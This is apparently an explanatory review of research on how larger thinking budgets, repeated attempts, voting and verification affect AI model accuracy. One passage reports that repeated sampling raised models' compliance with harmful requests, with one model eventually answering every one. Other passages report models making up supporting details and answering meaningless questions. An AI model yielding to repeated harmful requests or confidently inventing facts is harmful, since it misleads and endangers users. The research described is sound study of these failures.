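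Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues separated this improvement into three parts. Newer models solved more tasks at least twice in repeated runs on all six benchmarks analyzed, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens to solve them on four. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks.

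The gain from each additional token rose clearly with model release date on the cybersecurity challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly at all on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found no consistent trend in this gain in its own data, but it did find that performance levelled off in every release period and that the largest useful budget has grown over time.

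### What resubmission and feedback add

A larger token budget has no effect on an agent that has stopped producing new answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and 2% used up their budget. The other benchmarks were similar except TerminalBench, where about a third of the runs without feedback used up their budget.

Correctness feedback increased the gain from resubmission most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission there added 25.2 points with feedback, compared with 9.3 without, to the share of runs that produced a correct answer at some stage. The gain with feedback roughly doubled the share that were right at the first submission, to about half. An agent that learns its answer is wrong has a reason to abandon it, while one that receives only an acknowledgement tends to settle on the same answer again. On SWE-Bench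 Pro, the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks.

Models gained 90% of the benefit of resubmission within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. They needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, feedback reduced the number needed from 14 to 5.

In the main curves, a run counts as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the model gets no feedback, this is a form of coverage, and a user who receives only the final answer may see a lower solve rate. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. They did not fall on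 SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

With feedback, the run stops when the model submits the correct answer, so that answer is also its final one. This requires an outside check, which a programmer can often provide by running tests. But someone who can tell a model whether its answer to an exam question is right already knows the answer, so the 25.2-point gain is mainly evidence of what the model can find when it is told whether its answers are right.

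### One long run or ten shorter ones

A fixed number of tokens can be used for one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their recorded runs to compare the success rate of one 10-million-token run with pass@10 for runs of one million tokens each. Pass@10 measures coverage, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds, so it leaves out the problem of choosing among the ten answers.

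The next table gives the results at each benchmark's largest budget, averaged over the six models. The last column is the score of one run divided by the coverage of ten runs. To match the single run, a system choosing among the ten answers must pick a correct one at least this often when one exists.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs (coverage) | Correct choices needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
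| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 69% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 96% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 96% |

The break-even figures use the single-run scores without adjustment, although those scores also count a run as successful if any submission within it is correct. The figures suggest that on the two software benchmarks and FrontierMath, splitting the budget across several runs beats a single run only if the system can pick out a correct answer almost perfectly. Software tests can sometimes come close to that, but a model's own judgement often does not.

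The HealthBench gain is probably too high for a second reason. HealthBench uses a continuous score, which the researchers converted to pass or fail at 0.38. Scores from the grader, GPT-4o-mini, typically differed from those of two stronger models by about 0.24, in either direction. The measure counts the best of many scores, so it favours the ones that are too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel, which is true of an average but not of this measure. The problem hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

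Splitting a token budget also requires each short run to be long enough to succeed. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it took 5–10 million on TerminalBench, 9–10 million on FrontierMath and 23–30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks, and some lost. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had lower coverage with ten short runs than their success rate with one long run, even though coverage assumes a perfect choice among the ten. Opus 4.6 also lost on TerminalBench.

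In a follow-up study, *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. Many short runs may therefore not replace a long one. If a task usually takes between three and eight million tokens, ten runs of one million will almost always fail, while one run of ten million will usually succeed. This resembles the theoretical result on following a string of links, where any number of chains that are too short do no better than guessing, although an agent's task has no exact minimum length.

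The same finding explains the smooth curves. Each task has a fairly abrupt threshold, but the thresholds are spread over several orders of magnitude, so the overall success rate rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget as more tasks pass their thresholds. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using only 20 runs cut off at one million tokens, whereas the full test used 535 runs with budgets of 50 million tokens each, but they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

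Cutting a recorded run short is also not quite the same as running an agent with a small budget. METR points out that people plan differently for a day of work than for a week, and that an agent that knows its budget may too. An agent that expected only one million tokens might skip a long exploration and submit sooner. The comparison may therefore underestimate what short runs can do, though METR is unsure how large this effect is.

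### How tokens grow with the length of a task

AISI found that tasks with higher thresholds also tend to take people longer. It studied 211 software-engineering tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity challenges, comparing the time a skilled human would need for each task with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it. Using the lowest token count reduces the effect of wasteful runs, so the relation probably reflects how much work a task contains. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has so far examined only these two fields.

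The exact rate of growth is unsettled. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, which would mean that a task 60 times as long takes 18 to 60 times as many tokens. But AISI also gives rough examples that rise much faster: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work. The increase from a minute to an hour is about a thousandfold. AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

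A fixed thinking budget falls short on long tasks first. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company's computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take an engineer weeks.

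The budget therefore affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Researchers often describe an agent by its time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes with a given probability. AISI estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget.

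### Larger tasks or more compute per task

Token use can rise because agents spend more compute on the same tasks or because they take on larger tasks, and these causes have different consequences for cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates them by comparing an agent's cost with what a person would cost for the same work.

Suppose an agent spends $5 on a job that a person would do for $100. A better agent later spends $50 on a job ten times larger, for which a person would charge $1,000. The agent still costs 5% as much as a person, and Redwood Research regards this as simply doing a larger task. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for cases where developers get a better result on the original job by spending more. Raising the spending from $5 to $50, for example, takes the cost from 5% to 50% of a person's.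 Developers can repeat the first kind of progress many times, but the second soon makes the agent as expensive as a person.

The distinction is a response to Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which argues that extra compute per answer has driven most recent progress. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from agents handling larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the methods that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But its graphs illustrate the idea with invented data, so they don't show how much each cause contributed. One reader suggested checking directly whether the cost of a run is growing faster than the length of the tasks.

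In a February 2026 comment on the Redwood post, Ord pointed to actual curves showing that agents initially do better than Redwood assumed. At low budgets, some models' time horizons seem to grow as about the fifth power of compute. This growth cannot continue for long, since each doubling of the budget would multiply the time horizon by 32. Ord agreed that it would strengthen the case for treating low budgets separately from higher ones, where returns are poor.

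AISI's time horizons can be used to roughly apply Redwood's test to the later stretch. Raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 20 and the time horizon by seven. The limit per hour of human work therefore nearly triples, from about 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. Most of the additional budget goes with longer tasks, but the increase in tokens per hour of human work is inference scaling in Redwood's sense.

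### Budgets beyond those used in training

Reasoning models learn to use long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. During training, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the process strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. Each attempt has a maximum length. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether a model can make good use of more compute than it ever used on one task in training, and calls this ability compute extrapolation.

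A model trained on chains of up to 100,000 tokens, for example, might improve up to that length but gain nothing more from thinking for a million. Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had this limit. The tiny gain from adding "Wait" to the reasoning of a model trained on R1's outputs is consistent with that view, although it tests only one crude way of extending the reasoning. Tillman believes laboratories began to overcome the limit only within the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields.

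The definition needs a reference point that a few unusual training tasks cannot shift. Tillman therefore sets the limit N so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond it. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope compares further gains with the earlier trend. If f(x) is a curve fitted to the model's performance at budgets up to N, the slope at a larger budget x is the number p for which

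performance at x = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)].

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 60% there, and each tenfold increase up to that point added ten percentage points. The trend predicts 70% at a million tokens. If the model actually scores 65%, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope is 0.5. If its score stops rising at two million tokens, which is 20 times N, the ceiling is 20. A slope of 1 would mean that the training limit makes no difference.

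Tillman expects larger thinking budgets to have a high ceiling where a model can recognize small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking, and a lower one where progress is hard to judge. Teams of agents or better management of the context window could raise these ceilings. Context compaction, one way to manage the window, might help because it can keep each call to the model at a familiar length while the whole run becomes far longer.

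Outsiders can rarely measure any of this because developers do not publish how much compute their training tasks used. AISI's curves show models improving up to 50 million tokens, but without N they cannot tell whether that is beyond the training range. If it is, a developer's experience during training would poorly predict what the model can do at a large budget, and tests for dangerous abilities would have to cover budgets the developer has never tried.

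### Results from late 2026

Models have since become much stronger than those in the AISI study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room for a larger budget to help. In *DecompGym* (2026), eleven models had up to ten attempts to design each algorithm for breaking a large problem into smaller ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never needed a second attempt. Most of the other models used more tokens when they could reflect on a failed solution and revise it.

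Tasks with more room for improvement still show gains that shrink as the budget grows. *OpenRUA* (2026) had models control robots by writing and running code, and measured how many runs had succeeded by each point in the budget. Returns diminished within the tested range, and large differences between models remained.

The robot tests also show that more thinking at each step can make a whole task cheaper. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's typical output rose from 90 to 122 tokens per turn, but the average cost of a run fell from $11.80 to $10.00. Most of an agent's tokens can come from rereading its history, so a few more tokens of thought reduce the total cost if they save a turn.

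Newer models often reach the same result with less text. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra scored two points higher on a set of coding tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using about a third of the tokens. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times as high, so the total cost was about the same. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of how well two different models reason, and are more useful for comparing runs of the same model.

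Measuring the effect of a larger thinking budget also requires keeping the test software the same. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort, using the standard software from the foundation that runs the test. It scored 99.9% when a different program connected the model to the puzzles. The 37-point difference is about three times the average gain from larger budgets on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

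## When longer thinking makes answers worse

Larger thinking budgets usually raise average accuracy or, as on HealthBench, leave it about the same. On some tasks, though, accuracy falls as a model thinks longer, which researchers call inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect and found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, so they designed new tasks and gave them to nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

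### Easy questions with distractors

In the simplest task, the prompt tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds between one and five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. A second version uses Python snippets as the distractors.

Gema and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they requested a set number of thinking tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096, or used the low, medium and high settings built into OpenAI's models. Models followed these requests only loosely, so the researchers compared average accuracy at each requested budget. In the natural setup, the researchers gave no instructions about length. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers from shortest to longest. They then compared accuracy across the five ranks.

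Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with longer reasoning in both setups. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, though only in the natural setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed roughly the same on the probability version when asked to think more. On the Python version, o3 improved with more thinking, while Opus 4's accuracy dropped to about 80%.

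The written reasoning suggests that the errors arise because the models try to use everything in the prompt. They often consider the simple answer, then return to the distractors and end with a wrong count.

Familiar wording can have a similar effect. One question describes a room in which there is a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 often recognized the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and began to solve it. They did worse with more thinking. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognize.

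In another task, models predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Results for other models varied, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved. Adding 8 or 16 examples of real students and their grades to the prompt made all the models more accurate, and in the controlled setup longer thinking stopped making a difference for eight of the nine.

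The hardest task used zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out from a list of clues which person has which job, house or pet. Asking the models to think longer had mixed effects, and several improved. But in the natural setup, longer solutions were less accurate for all the models. In the shortest solutions, the models tended to work through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried one hypothesis after another and kept doubting their earlier deductions.

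### Separating length from difficulty

Error rates can rise with the length of thinking even when the extra thinking doesn't cause the errors, because models think longer on harder questions. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, but uses 10,000 on each hard one and gets 40% right. A plot of accuracy against length would show a 55-point drop, even if the extra thinking helped on every hard question.

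Ranking the answers within each question avoids this mistake, since every question contributes one answer to each rank. But it doesn't remove a second confound, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. A model may become confused on a particular attempt, and the confusion may cause both a long chain and a wrong answer. Stopping such a chain early would save tokens but wouldn't produce the right answer.

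This objection is strong for the natural setup but much weaker for the controlled one, where every question appears at every requested budget and the averages include all the answers, confused or not. Opus 4's decline on the counting task is therefore good evidence that asking for longer thinking causes errors, though an instruction to "think harder" may itself suggest that the question is difficult. R1's fall from 70% to 30% and the consistent decline on zebra puzzles are weaker evidence because they appeared only in the natural setup.

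*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares answers of different lengths to the same question, and separates the questions by difficulty. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model almost always or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and lower for answers that were shorter or longer than that.

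A more direct method is to compare the answers a model gives at different points in the same chain of thought. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) did this for six models, sampling 16 chains per question and requesting 16 answers at each of several points along a chain. Depending on the model, 41–74% of the thinking came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 6–13 percentage points below that peak.

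These losses may be overestimated. Accuracy at each point is measured from 16 answers, so a chain whose true accuracy stays at 50% will often reach 62% somewhere by chance. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but those that changed it lowered it more often than they raised it. The best stopping point varied considerably between chains for the same question, so it is hard to choose a cutoff in advance.

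### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Accuracy alone does not indicate whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance measures how widely the individual answers spread around that average.

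Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100, and two models each answer it four times.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 72, 92, 112, 132 | 102 | 4 | 500 | 504 |
| Consistent | 118, 120, 124, 126 | 122 | 484 | 10 | 494 |

The two models are about equally inaccurate on a single attempt. Averaging four independent answers divides the variance by four but doesn't change the bias. The expected squared error of the scattered model drops from 504 to 129, while that of the consistent model drops only from 494 to 486.5. If a thousand more answers from the consistent model were averaged, the result would still be about 22 too high.

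Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. In the example, it is 99% for the scattered model and 2% for the consistent one. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the formula that compares the probabilities a model gives to the options. A model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes if its bias shrinks faster than its variance.

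The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning. They acknowledge that this comparison partly reflects difficulty, so they also split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half, and did the same for each programming task using the number of actions. The longer halves were nearly as accurate as the shorter ones but still clearly more incoherent, meaning that their mistakes agreed less with one another.

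Choosing a higher budget setting, by contrast, improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger budgets allow more backtracking and correction. An attempt that happens to run long is therefore a warning sign, even when a larger budget helps overall.

They also tested averaging directly, using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias did not change. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually cannot undo an action, such as sending an email, and start again.

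The distractor and student-grade tasks seem to involve both kinds of error. When Opus 4 gives too much weight to sleep and stress, its predictions shift consistently, so averaging more predictions would help little. The example students help because they add information about what predicts grades. On both versions of the counting task, Opus 4 was right about 80% of the time or more. If its mistakes are spread over many questions rather than concentrated in a few that it always gets wrong, taking the most common answer from several attempts would remove most of them.

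### Questions that depend on stored facts

Longer thinking cannot give a model a fact it lacks, such as someone's date of birth. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without a search engine. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They counted wrong answers as hallucinations and recorded refusals separately.

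More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. The reasoning of o4-mini became more than eight times as long with almost no change in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved at first, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short.

Hallucinations often increased as models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 9 points for GPT-5 and 25 for the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Most of the new errors, including 95% of those gpt-oss-20b made on SimpleQA, came from questions that the models had previously declined to answer.

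Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right and 20 wrong. If longer thinking leads it to attempt 60 and it still gets 20 right, its wrong answers double to 40 while its accuracy over all 100 questions stays at 20%. Longer thinking can also lead a model to attempt fewer questions. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less with more thinking, but in 93% of the SimpleQA cases where a hallucination disappeared, the model had declined to answer instead of finding the correct answer.

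In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, a guess can turn into a confident answer. In one example, the model first writes that a researcher received an award "maybe in 2005". It then makes up supporting details and expresses fair confidence in the date, which is wrong. On average, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. The high-effort chains are several times as long, so the wrong answer may not appear any earlier in tokens, but much more reasoning follows it.

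Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with information theory. Everything a model writes while thinking comes from the question, its fixed weights and random choices. Thinking can help it find or combine information in the weights, but cannot add facts about the world. If a question has m equally likely answers and the weights contain an amount of information I about which is correct, then

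chance of failing to give the correct answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

If a model's weights contain no information about a person's birthday, which could be any of 365 dates, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 88%, however long the model thinks. The true rate is higher, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The formula sets an upper limit on accuracy but does not predict whether a model will guess or decline, so the rise in hallucinations is a separate experimental finding.

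Even if the argument is right, thinking may help with facts that a model has stored but cannot easily recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that turning reasoning on let models reach correct answers that were otherwise almost unreachable, even on simple questions with no steps to work out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not give directly, compared with under 20% of those they had not stored.

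These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who mainly compared shorter with longer thinking and also note that turning thinking on can help. But recalling related facts carries a risk. Gekhman and colleagues found that a false statement in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely, and that favouring reasoning without false statements improved accuracy.

Access to outside information changed the effect of longer thinking. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions that required finding obscure documents. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

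### Revisions that stop changing the answer

Repeated revision can spoil correct answers, and it can also leave wrong ones uncorrected. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* describes how a model that keeps revising its work can settle into an attractor, a set of similar answers that it is unlikely to leave. This is useful if the answers are correct, but if they are wrong, further revision mostly repeats the mistake.

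The experiments tested three methods on mathematics problems and games. In one, the model criticized and rewrote its answer. In another, it summarized its work and tried again from the summary. In the third, it kept 12 answers at a time and combined them to write new ones. Across three open-weight models and three sets of problems, an average of 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds.

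The researchers compared pairs of runs by the same model on the same question to find attractors that kept the model from reaching a correct answer. In 15.4% of the pairs where both runs ended in attractors, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other included a correct one. The model could have solved those problems but settled too early. The researchers estimate that escaping such attractors could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

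An attractor looks like bias within a single run, because every revision gives much the same wrong answer. It can look like variance across runs, since a fresh start may lead to a different answer. Starting over can therefore help more than revising again.

Switching randomly between models also helped, because an answer that traps one model may not trap another. Mixing gpt-oss-120b with two weaker models reduced the share of runs trapped in the first four rounds by an average of 21.2 percentage points. The share of problems on which it reached a correct answer was also 3.3 percentage points higher than with the same number of independent attempts. But mixed runs also abandoned correct answers more often. Final accuracy improved only when the researchers balanced mixing with use of the strongest model alone, and the gain was about two points. The experiments did not include frontier models.

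### Which problems remain in newer models

Tests of models released in late 2026 mostly show that higher effort settings help or make little difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar versions. Its strictest score requires a model to answer all four versions correctly four times each. Raising effort from low to the highest setting increased this score from 74% to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 35% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings, despite writing over 12 times as many reasoning tokens at the higher one.

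Higher effort helped much less when questions depended on seeing an image correctly. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The models also often did little thinking. Astra wrote an average of 14 tokens at low effort and 204 at the highest, so its improvement does not show what would happen over thousands of tokens.

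Results on longer tasks are similar, with some exceptions. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), where agents analyse company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models scored higher with each increase in effort. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 32.6 at the lowest setting to 59.5 at the highest. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 18.3 at low effort to 26.9 at medium, then levelled off. Longer reasoning fills the context window sooner, and all 65 runs that filled it were by Qwen 3.8 Max.

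Long thinking can do more harm when there is a time limit. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gave agents 25 minutes to find faults in neural networks. On nine problems, Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 25% at its highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 12% at low effort to 24% at its highest. With so few problems, these differences are uncertain. On all 42 problems, Neon still had a higher average score at medium effort than at its highest setting, but it fully solved slightly fewer trials at medium (22 against 24).

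Small declines between settings also need careful interpretation. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models could interpret words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on context. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse at maximum effort than at high effort, but its scores varied by no more than about two percentage points across all settings. On the same task, GPT-5.2's score rose from 16% without reasoning to 94% at its highest setting.

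Some of the failures from 2025 have persisted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. They do not show that more thinking makes this mistake more common. They chose questions that had made earlier models fail, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

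The evidence on distractors comes from somewhat older models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant documents, old conversations or misleading passages to eleven existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 38% with passages written to resemble the question. Longer reasoning again went with lower accuracy when distractors were present, but the models were not made to reason for longer, so part of the link may be that confusion led to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Training that rewarded models for identifying the useful material made them more resistant to distractors.

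Longer thinking may also lead models to answer questions that make no sense. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, tested models available up to early 2026 on 100 questions that use real technical terms in meaningless ways. Turning on reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic less likely to reject these questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, clearly rejecting 91%, although it was one of the three models that graded the answers. Arena suggests that training teaches reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use extra thinking to construct an answer.

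Thinking is also a poor substitute for looking things up. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 questions about data files that it could open with a tool. On one set of 104 tasks, the model answered without the tool 89% of the time at its default effort and 78% at high effort. At high effort, it scored 0.49 when it used the tool and 0.20 when it did not, though the tasks on which it used the tool may have been easier. Its overall accuracy did not clearly improve with more thinking. The model stopped routinely skipping the tool only when the setup required evidence from outside the model.

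## Choosing the right answer among many attempts

A system can attempt the same problem many times and return one of the answers, instead of lengthening one chain of thought. If each attempt is long enough to succeed, more attempts raise the chance that at least one answer is correct, which is called coverage. The system still has to pick out a correct answer, and most methods for doing so stop improving with more attempts long before coverage does.

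### How coverage grows

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 20%, each attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by a fifth, leaving 11% after ten attempts. But p varies between problems, so using a benchmark's average success rate in the formula overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. The open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27% of the time, so the formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts. Applying the formula to each problem separately and averaging the results gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

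Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that estimating coverage from the average success rate overstates it whenever success rates vary across problems. Extra attempts on an easy problem add almost nothing once one has succeeded, and they can't make up for failures on a hard problem. Suppose a benchmark's success rates range evenly from 0 to 100%. Using the 50% average, we would expect 99.9% coverage after ten attempts. But the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts is actually 1/(N + 1), so coverage is 91% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

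Many benchmarks have more nearly impossible problems than this one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N, while the average over a benchmark can fall only as a power law, N^(−b). The exponent b is smaller when more problems have success rates close to zero. If b is 0.3, each halving of the average failure rate takes about ten times as many attempts. They found this pattern in mathematics problems and in repeated attempts to make models answer harmful requests. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which eventually answered every harmful request. Because no request was nearly impossible, the attacks' success rate rose faster than a power law.

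Even when coverage grows slowly, many attempts can add up to a large gain. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew by a factor of 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

If a model has no chance of solving a problem, more attempts don't help. Adding a second model helps only if it succeeds where the first one fails, and Iyengar found that models mostly fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five it would have added if their failures were independent. In the related benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, 26 of the 500 software issues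 were not solved by any of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

Coverage can also overstate a model's ability when there are few possible answers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues measured the best of five attempts by nine models from 2024 and early 2025. On GPQA's science questions, GPT-4o averaged 48% per attempt and had 74% coverage, close to the best reasoning model's average of 78%. But each GPQA question has four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. On logic puzzles with many possible answers, GPT-4o's coverage was only 35%, while the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96%.

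### What a vote can recover

Success is coverage multiplied by the chance of choosing a correct answer when there is one, so a system can fail either to produce a correct answer or to choose it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which studies agents that write mathematical proofs, separates these failures by comparing an agent's final choice with a random pick among its finished candidates. An agent with no correct candidate needs to explore better, while one that submits an incorrect proof despite having a correct one needs to assess its work better.

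The simplest way to choose is to return the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and its other answers all differ. As the number of attempts grows, the common wrong answer wins almost every vote, so accuracy falls from 30% towards zero, while coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, rises towards 100%. If no single wrong answer appeared more than 10% of the time, the right answer would win nearly every large vote, even though 70% of the attempts would still be wrong.

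Bay and Yearick prove that voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They analysed 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the correct votes came from problems where its wrong answers varied enough for the right answer to be the most common.

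Iyengar reports a wider gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where voting stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%. The size of the gap depends on the model and the task. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Bay and Yearick found that voting reached 87% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 97% for the 70-billion-parameter one, while coverage was 100% for both after 10,000 attempts. These models date from 2024.

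Bay and Yearick conclude that recognizing a right answer is harder than generating one. That is true after thousands of attempts, when nearly every problem has at least one correct answer among them, but three or four attempts may often include none.

A vote uses only how often each answer appears. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reliable selection needs another signal, such as software tests, a proof checker or a trained reviewer with relevant information.

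### A verifier that accepts or rejects

Iyengar derives an exact formula for how often a system succeeds when a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

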